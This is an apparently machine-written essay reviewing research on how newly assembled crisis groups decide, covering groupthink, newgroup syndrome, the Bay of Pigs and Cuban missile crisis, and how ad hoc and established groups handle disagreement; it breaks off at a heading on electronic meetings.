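# How well newly assembled groups decide in a crisis

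## What an ad hoc crisis group is and how its decisions are judged

An ad hoc crisis group is a new group that a leader forms to handle an actual or expected problem, and that breaks up afterwards. President Harry Truman gathered one in June 1950, after North Korea invaded South Korea, and President John F. Kennedy gathered another in October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Companies do the same when a product injures its buyers or an intruder gets into their network. AI companies may do it when one of their models causes harm, or when they have to decide whether to release a new one. The opposite is an established group, such as a standing committee, whose members have worked together before and expect to do so again.

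The people in an ad hoc group may be senior and very able, but they often lack practice in deciding things together. Researchers have used foreign policy cases, laboratory experiments and studies of airline crews and disaster response to find out how much this harms the group's decisions. Their results are hard to compare unless "crisis", "new" and "good decision" are carefully defined.

### What counts as a crisis

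*International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (Hermann, 1969) defines a crisis as a situation that threatens high-priority goals of the people who must decide, leaves them little time to respond before the situation changes, and takes them by surprise. Charles Hermann proposed this narrow definition because, he argued, writers applied the word to almost any urgent problem, so studying one crisis taught little about the next. Foreign policy researchers still use his definition.

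All three traits depend on what the decision-makers perceive, so the same event can be a crisis for one government and an expected move for another. The traits also vary in degree. Truman took from a Sunday evening to the following Friday morning to commit ground troops to Korea. Kennedy ordered a blockade a week after his first meeting on the missiles. Hermann counts both periods as short, though officials who detect a missile already in flight would have far less time. He does not count the 1958 Soviet ultimatum over Berlin as a crisis for the United States, however serious it was.

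Hermann required all three traits because he expected people to decide differently when they occur together. If the threat is high and time is short but officials saw the problem coming, they probably have a plan. General Lucius Clay had already proposed an airlift in April 1948, and when the Soviet Union cut off traffic to Berlin that June, he called for one to start the next day. If the threat is a surprise but officials have plenty of time, they can look for new options, as the Americans did in early 1947 after Britain told them it would stop supporting Greece. That search led to the Marshall Plan, the aid programme to rebuild Western Europe.

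Hermann predicted that when a situation combined threat, time pressure and surprise, the highest officials would make the decision themselves. Because they had so little new information, they would rely on analogies with past events or on their existing beliefs about the adversary. They would keep personal quarrels down because they felt a need to agree eventually, and they would tend to do too much or too little. Hermann illustrated these hypotheses with cases but did not test them in that essay.

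### Why leaders form new groups

Roberts (1988), in *The Individual and the Group*, distinguishes standing, formal crisis teams from informal ones. In the United States, the formal teams have included the National Security Council and, below it, the Washington Special Actions Group, a committee of senior officials. An informal team is a circle of advisers whom the president picks for the occasion, as in Korea and the missile crisis. According to Roberts, the president can shape the group to suit his own way of making decisions.

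Personal taste only partly explains why leaders set up ad hoc groups. Almost by definition, no department has a plan for a surprise, and it may fall under the responsibilities of several departments or of none. Top officials can also commit the government on their own authority, which lets them skip the usual procedures when there is no time for them. Hermann thought that leaders might also set up ad hoc groups for slower high-threat problems, but that these groups would have less freedom to bypass the bureaucracy.

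That freedom has drawbacks. A standing committee normally has a staff, a way of circulating papers and some shared understanding of who gets consulted. A group of chosen advisers has these things only if someone supplies them. A leader who picks the members can also unintentionally pick people who already agree with him. In *Crisis Management*, a literature review for the Pentagon's research agency, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) recommended giving crisis tasks to established groups.

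### Four kinds of newness

"New group" can mean at least four things, and studies often run them together.

The members of an ad hoc crisis group may be new to one another. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) describes a 1977 experiment in which Flowers gave teams of undergraduates a "crisis" over a school personnel problem. Some of the teams were made up of students who did not know each other. This is the plainest sense in which a group can be new, and team familiarity is the term for how much the members have worked together before.

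A group can also be new even if its members have worked together before. Most of the advisers Kennedy called together during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 had served in his administration since early 1961. They knew each other's habits and opinions but had never met as a group with this membership and this job.

Members of a crisis group may also be new to their offices. Kennedy's administration was three months old when it launched the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961. A newly appointed official may not yet know what his own department can do or which of its assurances to doubt, even if he has known everyone else in the room for years.

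Finally, an established group can be new to its task. The trustees of Kent State University were a standing board, but running a university gives a board little practice at handling a bitter public controversy. They faced one in 1977 because they had decided to extend a gymnasium over part of the ground where students and the Ohio National Guard had clashed in 1970.

These distinctions matter because each kind of newness is likely to cause different problems. Strangers do not know who in the group knows what, while old colleagues in a new group may know this but still have no agreed procedure. The effects are hard to separate in real cases because several kinds of newness tend to occur together. After an election, for example, people who are new to their offices are often new to each other too. A historian who finds that such a group decided badly cannot easily tell which kind of newness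 was responsible. A laboratory experiment with students who are strangers can isolate unfamiliarity, but the students do not represent departments or have new offices to learn. Applying a result about one kind of newness to another therefore requires an argument.

### Judging the decision apart from the result

Researchers judge a group's decision by its quality, meaning how well the group defined the problem, searched for options, weighed risks and planned for failure. The outcome is a poor measure of quality because a careful decision can end badly if the adversary does something nobody could have foreseen, and a careless one can succeed by luck.

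The standard checklist comes from the psychologist Irving Janis. In the form that he and Leon Mann published in 1977, which Aldag and Fuller reproduce, it has seven defects:

- The group surveys only some of the available alternatives, often one or two.
- It surveys its objectives incompletely, so that members never settle everything the decision is supposed to achieve.
- It does not go back to its preferred choice to look for risks and drawbacks.
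- It does not go back to the alternatives it rejected early to see whether it missed some merit in them.
- It searches poorly for information, for instance by not asking experts.
- It processes information with a bias, accepting what supports its preference and discounting the rest.
- It makes no contingency plans for the case where things go wrong.

Beckner (2012), in *Decision-Making during National Security Crisis*, explains that Janis considered a decision process high-quality when it was relatively free of these defects. Researchers can therefore measure quality by counting defects, but a simple count is rather crude because it gives a missing contingency plan the same weight as a failure to work out what the decision was meant to achieve.

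Janis argued from a handful of cases that a better process leads to better results, with the Bay of Pigs as his model of a bad process and the missile crisis as his model of a good one. Schafer and Crichlow (2010) point out in *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* that he chose clear successes and clear failures and then judged the process in each case himself. This is a problem because someone who already knows that an invasion failed will easily find faults in the planning.

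Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, studied nineteen international crises from 1945 to 1975 in which American presidents had to decide, a wider set of cases than Janis's own. They examined each for the seven defects and had outside experts rate the outcome's effect on vital American interests and on international conflict. The number of defects in the decision process correlated with worse outcomes for American interests and with increased conflict, as Janis expected.

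Two years later, David Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, criticized the study by focusing on its best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that Herek, Janis and Huth had relied on sources that looked incomplete in light of new evidence. He thought this cast doubt on both their conclusions and their criteria for assessing the quality of decision making. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

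Recoding one crisis out of nineteen would probably not erase the overall pattern, but Welch's complaint about sources applies to more than the missile crisis. If the coders could be misled about the case with the fullest record, their coding of the other eighteen is presumably even less reliable. The errors may not be random either, because people who write memoirs have good reason to describe the meetings as chaotic if the policy failed and careful if it succeeded. A researcher who codes from such accounts would find a link between process and outcome even if none existed. Having outside experts rate the outcomes does not fix this, because the bias is in the accounts of the process.

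Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow repeated the exercise on later cases in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), which covers thirty-one decisions from 1975 through 1993. They defined each feature of the process and coded every case from extensive reading of case studies, while a survey of twenty-one foreign policy experts supplied the outcome scores. They sorted the possible influences into features of the situation, such as stress and shortage of time, features of how the group was set up, and faults in how it handled information. They then used regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the scores after accounting for the others. The situation mattered very little, but both group structure and the handling of information were significantly related to the scores for national interests and the level of conflict.

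Their 2010 book extended the set to thirty-nine cases across nine administrations. The experts who rated the outcomes did not know the hypotheses. Coders marked each possible fault in a group's process as present or absent, using a written definition. A group showed "poor information search", for example, if it failed to seek available facts that it needed to weigh its options, whether out of arrogance, ignorance or undue deference, or because it chose not to call someone who knew. Each case's score was its total number of faults, and many cases fell between good and bad. Schafer and Crichlow describe the link between process and outcome as probabilistic, since some good processes ended badly and some bad ones ended well.

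The result about the situation also held in the larger set. Fulton (2010), a former American diplomat who reviewed the book, notes that only one of its eleven situational variables was statistically significant. This is encouraging for anyone who has to set up a crisis group, since a leader can change how the group works but can rarely change the threat or the deadline.

There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. Fulton counts thirty-seven variables in the full model, for thirty-nine cases. Combining individual faults into a score eases that problem, but conclusions about any single factor remain fragile. Schafer and Crichlow coded the decision process themselves from histories, memoirs and journalism, so hindsight may have influenced their judgements too. Many of their cases, including President Reagan's 1983 proposal for a missile defence system and the steel tariffs of 2002,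 were not crises in Hermann's sense, because the White House could take them up more or less when it liked. The claim that time pressure hardly matters is therefore weakest for the situations in which leaders form ad hoc groups.

The seven defects probably make bad outcomes more likely, but it is much less clear by how much. They can also vary from one decision to the next among the same people. Beckner judged the Kennedy administration's process poor at the Bay of Pigs, better in the missile crisis and poor again over Vietnam, although the team was largely the same. She was the only coder and knew how each decision had turned out, but the differences are hard to explain by a change in the advisers' ability.

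### Groupthink, and why new groups are a puzzle for it

Janis used groupthink to explain why capable people commit these defects. In a cohesive group, members are strongly attached to the group and want to stay in it. They come to value agreement above critical appraisal of the options, so they move towards consensus and hold back their doubts. Janis called this tendency concurrence-seeking. It shows in eight symptoms: an illusion of invulnerability, a belief in the group's own morality, shared rationalisation of warnings, stereotyped views of outsiders, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, pressure on dissenters, and "mindguards", members who take it on themselves to shield the group from unwelcome information. The seven defects then result. As Aldag and Fuller set out the theory, moderate to high cohesiveness is necessary but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes likely when the group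 is also insulated from outside views, has a leader who pushes his own preference, lacks methodical procedures, or consists of people with similar backgrounds and beliefs, and when it is under heavy stress.

Experiments have given little support to the part about cohesiveness. Flowers trained some leaders of the student teams described above to press for their own solution and others to invite discussion. Teams with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the students knew each other made no difference, but acquaintance is a weak measure of cohesiveness, since people can know each other well and not get on. Courtright manipulated cohesiveness by telling some first-year students that their team had been chosen to be compatible and others that they would probably dislike each other. The only significant effect he found was that, among teams also told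 to cooperate and told that time was short, the supposedly compatible ones disagreed less.

Evidence from real cases also gives the idea little support. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), a statistical analysis that builds on the 1987 study of nineteen crises, identifies five conditions behind the errors, including the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership and the lack of a tradition of methodical procedures. Cohesiveness is not one of the five. The psychologists Esser and Lindoerfer coded the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and counted twice as many signs of groupthink as signs against it, but found no statement about how cohesive the group was. The signs became relatively more frequent as the launch approached, which Esser and Lindoerfer took as evidence of bad decision-making, but Aldag and Fuller caution that a group that is simply reaching a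 decision will also converge.

If attachment to the group, which usually takes time to grow, is a necessary condition for groupthink, then people who met yesterday should be fairly safe from premature agreement and should typically fail by not agreeing at all. *Beyond Groupthink* ('t Hart, Stern and Sundelius, 1997) points out that some high-level bodies do fail in that way. Yet Janis's most famous example of groupthink, the Bay of Pigs, was a decision by a government that had been in office for three months. Either those advisers had become cohesive remarkably fast, or people in new groups fall silent for some other reason. Eric Stern, one of the book's editors, took the second view. He argued that members of a new group drift into conformity because the group has no settled norms, roles or procedures. He called this newgroup syndrome and applied it to Kennedy's advisers.

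## Conformity in a group without settled norms: Kennedy's advisers and the Bay of Pigs

Stern first outlined newgroup syndrome with Bengt Sundelius, then developed it in a chapter of the 1997 book by 't Hart and colleagues. In Janis's account, advisers keep quiet to protect a group they value, whereas in Stern's they keep quiet because they do not yet know how the group works or how much objecting would hurt them.

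### From missing norms to early agreement

Members of an established group know, mostly from unwritten norms, whether a junior person may contradict a minister, whether the chair wants objections in the meeting or privately afterwards, and whose word settles a technical point. Members of a new group have to guess. Stern argued that because they are unsure of their own standing, they watch the leader for hints of what he wants. They also rely on whoever seems to be the expert, since they have not yet seen that person's mistakes.

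Someone with a doubt then has good reason to wait until he knows the others better. If several people wait, each takes the others' silence for agreement, and the group ends up adopting the first option that a powerful member puts forward. Hermann, Stein and colleagues (2001), in *Resolve, Accept, or Avoid*, call this premature closure, in which the group accepts a prominent option early without seriously examining its limits or comparing it with other options.

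The idea that new groups behave differently comes from stage theories of group development. Bruce Tuckman's 1965 version, the best known, has four stages: forming, storming, norming and performing. According to a Washington State University textbook, members in the forming stage wonder whether the others will accept them and who has the power, so they are polite and avoid conflict. This happens even if some of them already know each other. They quarrel in the storming stage, agree on rules in the norming stage, and only then work well together. Longley and Pruitt used this sequence to criticize Janis in 1980, arguing that people in the earliest stage are the most likely to hide their disagreement. A crisis group may have to make its most important decision while it is still forming.

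Tuckman's stages are a rather weak basis for a claim about crisis groups. He derived them mainly from studies of therapy and training groups, which do not have to reach a decision by a deadline. Gersick (1988), in *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, followed eight real teams from start to finish and found that they did not pass through a common series of stages. Each team settled on an approach in its first meeting, kept to it for about half its allotted time, then changed it abruptly as members became aware of the deadline.

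Gersick's finding weakens the stage theory that Stern borrowed more than it weakens his hypothesis. If a team's habits form in the first meeting, a first meeting in which nobody objects could do lasting harm, but there is less reason to expect a few more weeks together to fix the problem. Stage theory also gives no estimate of how long the forming stage lasts, so it is hard to say when a group has stopped being new.

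Because members take their cues from the leader, the leader is also best placed to counter conformity. He can say at the start that he wants criticism, tell members their responsibilities, and explain how the group will reach its decision. In *Leading in a crisis*, Stern, 't Hart and McConnell (2020) advise leaders to set out the group's mission without revealing early on which option they prefer. They also recommend authorising every member in advance to pull an "emergency brake" by objecting vigorously, and they give lawyers, engineers and virologists a particular duty to speak up on their own subjects. Newcomers then don't have to work out whether they are allowed to object.

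Experiments provide some support for this advice. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the research on groupthink and found four laboratory studies in which the leader affected the discussion as Janis had expected, plus a fifth with mixed results. In one of the four, by Richardson, groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts, and their members reported more self-censorship.

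### An inherited plan

President Dwight Eisenhower approved a covert programme against Fidel Castro's government in March 1960. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) first planned to slip small groups of Cuban exiles into the country as guerrillas, but by the end of the year it was preparing a larger force to land on a beach. The agency's director, Allen Dulles, and Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, briefed Kennedy in November, before he took office. On 17 April 1961, 87 days after the inauguration, about 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs on Cuba's south coast. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and took nearly 1,200 prisoners.

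Schulte (2010), in *Foreign Policy Mismanagement During American Presidential Transitions*, uses the term "holdover effect" for the difficulty of taking over a predecessor's projects and personnel. She adds that most officials in a new administration have never worked together. She argues that the transitions themselves helped cause the Bay of Pigs and the troubled intervention in Somalia that Bill Clinton inherited from George H. W. Bush. However, she chose to study two failures out of eleven transitions since the Second World War, so her cases cannot show how often transitions lead to failure.

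The group that discussed the landing changed from meeting to meeting. Its regulars included Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, Dulles, Bissell and members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House assistant, also attended. An early draft of Janis's *Groupthink* also lists Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, as a participant, but he learned the details only days before the landing.

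Many of these men barely knew each other. Kennedy first met Rusk and McNamara in December 1960, while he was choosing his cabinet, and McNamara came straight from the Ford Motor Company. But Dulles, Bissell and the chiefs had worked together under Eisenhower, and Bundy had known Bissell since studying economics under him at Yale. The group was therefore less uniformly new than Stern's label suggests, and closer to a team of veterans explaining their project to newcomers.

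The CIA presented the plan in a way that made it hard for the newcomers to check. Bissell had designed the operation and was also its main advocate. He kept it from most of the agency's own analysts, and when the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau asked to have his experts study it, Rusk refused. Briefers handed out papers at the start of a meeting and collected them at the end, so nobody could study them between meetings. They also stressed the risks of delay, warning that Castro would soon have Soviet jets and that Guatemala, where the exiles were training, wanted them gone. If Kennedy cancelled, he would have what Dulles called a "disposal problem", with more than a thousand angry men who could tell the world what the United States had been planning.

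In March, Bissell proposed landing near the town of Trinidad. Kennedy found this too conspicuous, and within days the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs instead. A beaten force might have escaped from Trinidad into the Escambray mountains, but the new beach was about 80 miles from them, across swamps. Several advisers continued to believe that the exiles could retreat to the mountains, although anyone could have found the mistake by looking at a map.

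The Joint Chiefs had earlier reported that the Trinidad plan had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who led their review later said he had meant about a 30 percent chance. The chiefs thought the new site was worse, but this opinion does not seem to have reached Kennedy clearly. Advisers who had worked with the chiefs for years would probably have recognized "fair" as a polite warning, or at least felt free to ask for a number.

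Kennedy had also dismantled much of Eisenhower's advisory system. Under Eisenhower, the National Security Council met almost weekly, a Planning Board of departmental officials debated papers beforehand, and an Operations Coordinating Board followed up on decisions. A Senate subcommittee had criticised this system as slow and overloaded with paperwork, and Kennedy preferred small, informal meetings. He abolished both boards and did not renew an outside panel that reviewed intelligence work. General Maxwell Taylor, who led the official inquiry after the invasion, reported that senior officials had directed the operation through ad hoc meetings, with no written operational plans in front of them and no arrangement for recording their conclusions.

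The new advisers probably suffered less from the abolition of the boards than from losing the habit of having staff scrutinize a proposal before their superiors met to decide on it. Eisenhower had sent covert operations to a small separate committee, so the Planning Board might never have examined the Bay of Pigs plan.

### The doubts nobody voiced in the room

Schlesinger opposed the landing and told Kennedy so in memoranda, but he said little in the meetings. He explained in his memoir that, as a professor new to government, he did not feel able to set his judgement against that of the secretaries of state and defense and the Joint Chiefs. Shortly before the invasion, Robert Kennedy took him aside at a party and told him that the president had made up his mind and that he should not push the matter. Under Secretary of State Chester Bowles, who once sat in for Rusk, wrote Rusk a memorandum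 against the plan, but Rusk did not pass it on to Kennedy. Rusk later wrote that he had expected the landing to fail and had not made his opposition clear.

On 4 April, Kennedy brought Senator William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, into one of the meetings. Fulbright attacked the plan at length. Nobody else supported him, including Schlesinger, who agreed with him. Fulbright was as new to the group as anyone, but his office did not depend on Kennedy, and he had no place in the group to lose. His behaviour fits Stern's claim that uncertainty about standing keeps people quiet, though a difference in temperament could explain it just as well.

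Esser describes how Clark McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases by asking whether the members of each group had really come to believe in the decision. McCauley called it internalisation if they had, and compliance if they agreed only in public. Janis had mostly described internalisation, but McCauley found compliance in two of the six decisions he counted as groupthink, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam. If Stern is right, we would expect compliance at the Bay of Pigs, because the newcomers he describes still have doubts but hide them.

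The evidence for these doubts varies in quality. Schlesinger and Bowles wrote theirs down before the landing. The evidence for Rusk's is what he said afterwards, and people who took part in a fiasco have a motive to remember opposing it.

Kennedy also knew of the objections despite the silence in the meetings, because he had read Schlesinger's memoranda and one from Fulbright. He may not have known how many of his advisers agreed with them, and none of his senior military advisers told him plainly that the landing was likely to fail. Hermann and colleagues point out that when the leader alone has the power to commit the government, the decision is his and not the group's, even if he meets constantly with advisers. Kennedy had that power. Newgroup syndrome can therefore account for the poor advice he received in the meetings, but his choice may also have had causes outside them.

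### Whether the advisers were too attached to one another

Janis's defenders can reply to Stern that a group may become cohesive before its members know each other well. Cohesiveness is usually defined to include everything that attracts people to a group, including the prestige of belonging, and advising a newly elected president is very prestigious. By that definition, the advisers of April 1961 could have been both strangers and cohesive, so their case cannot show whether Janis or Stern is right.

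Experiments are more useful here because the two theories predict opposite patterns of self-censorship. Janis would expect members of close groups to hold back more, while Stern would expect this of people who hardly know each other. Esser found three studies consistent with Stern's view. Carrie Leana compared student groups that had worked together on class projects with groups that had not. Each group had to recommend the order in which a company should lay off six employees, and each member had some information that the others lacked. The groups that had not worked together mentioned fewer of the facts. Moorhead and Montanari also studied students who had done class work together, and found less self-censorship in cohesive groups. Turner and her colleagues found the same when they created cohesiveness by having members wear group labels and talk about what they had in common.

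These results do not settle the matter. The cohesive groups in Moorhead and Montanari's study censored themselves less but also discouraged dissent more. In Leana's experiment, a student who did not mention a fact might have been shy, or might just not have seen why it mattered. In the experiment by Flowers described earlier, whether the students knew each other made no difference. Fear for one's standing is central to Stern's argument, and none of the students had a career at stake.

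*Groupthink* (1984), by Michael Callaway and James Esser, reports a pattern that could be consistent with both theories. In their experiment, groups ranked objects salvaged from a burning ship by their value for survival, and the researchers judged the rankings against those of experts. They told some groups that their members were compatible and gave only some groups a decision procedure. At first they found no significant effects. They then re-sorted the groups by how cohesive members said they had been. Groups of intermediate cohesiveness made the best decisions. Highly cohesive groups without a proper procedure tended to make the worst ones, and they showed little disagreement and a lot of confidence.

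If decision quality really peaks at moderate cohesiveness, strangers and close friends could both decide badly, perhaps for different reasons. But Callaway and Esser found this peak only after their planned analysis had failed, and the discussion itself may have affected how members rated their group's cohesiveness. People who have just agreed easily are likely to say that their group was close. Mullen and his colleagues later combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relation between cohesiveness and decision quality, though their data did suggest some harm in large groups held together by personal liking.

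Studies of historical cases give a similar picture. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues compared ten cases by sorting a standard set of statements about how a group works to match each source's account. Concurrence-seeking was strongly linked to faults in a group's structure and procedures, but only weakly to its cohesiveness. Esser, who reviewed this work, thought it too early to judge groupthink theory as a whole, but he thought both the experiments and the cases suggest that cohesiveness, in the sense of mutual attraction, is not a strong predictor.

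Part of the trouble may be that cohesiveness doesn't account for competing loyalties. Hermann and colleagues propose looking instead at primary group identity, meaning whether a member values the deciding group above his home department or any other body working on the problem. An official can admire everyone on a task force and still be more loyal to the department that decides his promotion. Dulles and Bissell had spent a year on the Cuban operation, and their main loyalty was probably to the CIA. Rusk and McNamara owed their positions to Kennedy, and neither had yet built much of a following in his department.

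Loyalty to a leader can keep people silent even in a group that is not new. Paul 't Hart studied the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. According to Esser, 't Hart concluded that members showed "anticipatory compliance", doing what they thought Reagan wanted, and that this did not require group spirit. Reagan had been president for more than four years by then. Deference to the leader is a step in Stern's explanation, but it evidently also occurs in established groups, so finding it at the Bay of Pigs does not prove that newness was the cause.

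### Political calculation and competition to be tough

Roderick Kramer (1998), in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, re-examined the Bay of Pigs using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that were unavailable to Janis. He concluded that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis thought. In his account, Kennedy judged the options mainly by their political consequences and wanted above all to avoid a political loss and damage to his reputation. Kennedy had attacked the Eisenhower administration over Cuba during the 1960 campaign. If he had then cancelled Eisenhower's own plan to remove Castro, the exiles and the Republicans would have publicized it.

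Political concerns explain two of Kennedy's choices that theories of group conformity do not. He gave up Trinidad as the landing site and cancelled a second air strike on the eve of the landing because he wanted to be able to deny American involvement. If political fear had settled the matter in his mind, a franker discussion might have changed the details but not the decision.

However, I do not think politics can replace the account of the meetings. A failed invasion would also be a political disaster, so a president who cared mainly about his reputation had good reason to find out how likely failure was. Kramer explains well why Kennedy wanted the plan to work, but less well why so many able people let him go ahead without a frank estimate of its chances.

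In notes that he never published but that came out later, Dulles wrote that the planners had expected Kennedy to send American forces if the landing was about to fail, and so had not pressed him on his refusal to do so. Experienced men had deliberately withheld something the others needed to know, which has little to do with conformity. Members who had dealt with Dulles for years might have suspected it. In that limited sense, the group's newness made it easier to mislead, even if nobody was afraid to speak.

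Bertram Raven offered another explanation in *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998). He suggested that both Kennedy's advisers and those around President Richard Nixon had a "runaway norm", in which members tried to outdo each other in extreme and unrestrained action against an enemy. Schlesinger's memoir gives this some support. He recalled that the plan's advocates could sound manly and practical by talking about firepower and landing craft, while its opponents had to appeal to intangibles such as America's reputation.

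The history of the plan fits Raven's idea less well. Its largest escalation, from guerrilla bands to a beach landing, came under Eisenhower, before Kennedy's group existed. Once Kennedy's advisers took it up, the plan became more restrained. Kennedy chose a quieter site, reduced the first air strike and publicly ruled out using American forces. A norm of toughness may have made doubters reluctant to speak, but it did not push this group towards bolder action. There is also no obvious reason such a norm would be stronger among newcomers. Research described in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022) indicates that small groups in general do not dilute hawkish biases, contrary to a common belief.

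### The missile crisis as a comparison

Stern's chapter "Probing the Plausibility of Newgroup Syndrome" is a plausibility probe, a preliminary study to judge whether a hypothesis deserves a proper test, and it covers one case. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test on further cases since 1997. The Cuban missile crisis is the natural second case, because it involved the same president and several of the same advisers.

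Kennedy gathered a new group on 16 October 1962, soon known as the Executive Committee, or ExComm. Most of its members had served together for about 21 months, and some had worked closely on Cuba. Robert Kennedy had been pressing a campaign of sabotage against Castro through the Special Group Augmented, a committee he chaired according to History News Network. Dulles and Bissell had left the government, and Taylor had just become chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

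| | Bay of Pigs, January to April 1961 | Missile crisis, October 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Time most members had served together | Under three months | About 21 months |
| The group itself | A loose and changing circle | A new committee |
| Source of the options | One plan from the CIA | The members, who developed several |
| Kennedy's part | He chaired the main meetings | He stayed away from some meetings |
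| Use of specialists | Bissell and Rusk kept most analysts out | Members called them in |
| Recent experience | An election victory | A failed invasion |

Kennedy had also changed how his advisers worked. He asked them to critique the whole problem, not only represent their departments. Smaller groups wrote up the cases for an air strike and for a blockade, then exchanged papers and criticized each other's reasoning. On the first day, Kennedy said he would certainly destroy the missiles from the air. Within the week he had chosen the blockade, after McNamara and others had argued against striking first.

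The comparison with ExComm is evidence against any theory that groups conform simply because they are new. ExComm's members began to disagree within hours of its formation, and they kept arguing after the president had shown his preference. If newgroup syndrome exists, it must depend on members being new to each other or to their jobs, or on a lack of rules for debate.

Janis's original emphasis on cohesiveness does not explain the improvement well either. After 21 months and a humiliating failure together, the advisers were presumably at least as attached to the group as they had been in April 1961, yet they debated far better. Janis credited the new procedures. If Raven's runaway norm had been at work, the group should have grown more belligerent, but several members moved from favoring an air strike to favoring a blockade. Political calculation was present in both cases. During the missile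 crisis, congressional elections were three weeks away and Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. Such calculation may well have influenced his choice each time, but it cannot easily explain why discussion improved.

The effects of familiarity and procedure are much harder to separate because both improved between the two crises. They may also depend on each other. Kennedy told the members of ExComm to ignore rank and question each other's specialities, which loosened their formal roles. Colleagues of nearly two years could probably do that without offence, but the same instruction might have alarmed strangers, who would have been even less sure of their place in the group. The advisers had also learned from the earlier failure, the CIA's leadership had changed, and nobody began with a finished plan to defend.

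McCauley's analysis, as Esser reports it, makes the contrast less sharp. He split the missile crisis into two decisions. The group quickly decided that it had to respond with military force, which McCauley classed as groupthink, and then considered carefully what form the force should take. So people who had worked together for 21 months could still settle a basic question hastily. McCauley also counted the conditions that are supposed to produce groupthink and found five of his eight in the careful second decision, the same number as at the Bay of Pigs. Counting these conditions therefore does not distinguish good decisions from bad ones, and some conditions must matter more than others.

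Two further cases help a little in separating the effects of familiarity from those of procedure. Beckner's verdict on Vietnam implies that familiarity is not enough, since Kennedy's advisers knew each other better than ever by then. The jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking in 1984 is a useful contrast, since jurors normally start as strangers. Neck and Moorhead, whose study Esser summarises, found most of the conditions for groupthink in that jury but none of its symptoms. They attributed this mainly to the jury's methodical way of reaching a decision. A jury differs considerably from a crisis group, since it has heard weeks of evidence and has no president leading the discussion. But this one is still an example of people without a shared past who examined a question properly because they had a good procedure.

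## How new and established groups handle disagreement

Once members have voiced their doubts, the group can back one side, compromise, or look for an option that nobody had in mind at the start. New and established groups may differ more in how they handle disagreement than in how much their members disagree.

### Compromise and invention

Jay Hall and Martha Williams published a comparison of established and ad hoc groups in 1966. They gave the groups a problem whose answers they could score for accuracy, then compared groups whose members disagreed a lot about the solution with groups whose members disagreed little. They also examined whether each group's answer adapted members' existing proposals or emerged from the discussion.

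The established groups made fewer errors overall than the ad hoc groups, and the gap was larger when conflict was high. The established groups' decisions were then substantially more accurate than when it was lower, while the ad hoc groups' decisions were slightly less accurate. According to the summary of the results in *Problems in the Use of Ad Hoc Structures in DOD Crisis Management* (Shapiro and Cummings, 1976), established groups reacted to conflict by generating new proposals, while ad hoc groups modified existing ones until they could agree.

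Splitting the difference between two plans can be worse than adopting either one. Suppose a river is about to flood two districts, and the town has ten repair crews. Each district needs eight crews to hold its flood wall. One official wants to send eight crews east and two west, and another wants the reverse. If they compromise on five crews each, both districts flood, whereas either original plan would have saved one. If they instead discuss why each wall needs eight crews, they may learn that two crews could open a gate upstream, which would reduce the need to four crews per wall. Ten crews would then be enough to keep both districts dry.

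Averaging works better when people are estimating a quantity and some guess too high while others guess too low. If one engineer expects the river to rise 80 centimetres, another expects 120, and it rises 105, their average of 100 is closer than either guess. But many crisis decisions are between options that can't be averaged, such as bombing the Cuban missile sites or blockading the island.

Shapiro and Cummings also report that established groups generated equally effective options at both levels of conflict, whereas ad hoc groups generated substantially worse ones when conflict was high. Compromise may therefore have been a sensible choice for ad hoc groups in high conflict, and telling them to generate more options would not necessarily help.

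Some of established groups' skill with conflict may also come from the departure of people who handled it badly, rather than from what members learned from each other. Shapiro and Cummings note that people who clash in a permanent organisation eventually change their own behaviour, change the others or leave. An experimenter who recruits established groups therefore gets the ones that survived.

Shapiro and Cummings found that disagreement about the task is generally associated with better decisions, up to a point, while personal conflict is harmful. They expected ad hoc groups to have more trouble with both. Members of a new group must work out who ranks above whom, which usually causes bad feeling, whereas a permanent organisation's formal structure settles much of this in advance. As a real case of too much disagreement, they cite Posner's analysis of the 1961 Berlin crisis, which describes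 Kennedy's task force as slow and unimaginative.

Shapiro and Cummings have thin evidence for their general claim that ad hoc groups handle disagreement about the task worse than established groups do. It is essentially the experiment by Hall and Williams plus this one case. They only read Posner as implying that the members in this case disagreed too much, and a group can also be unimaginative because nobody challenges the first idea.

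Some evidence also favours new groups. The psychologist Paul Torrance found that low-status members were more willing to disagree with proposals in temporary groups than in permanent ones, apparently because they had less at stake. This seems to conflict with newgroup syndrome, which predicts that newcomers will keep quiet to protect their standing. Both could be right if members speak up less when their future depends more on the rest of the group. A new cabinet secretary, for example, usually risks more by annoying the chair than someone on loan for an afternoon does.

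### Softened criticism in electronic meetings

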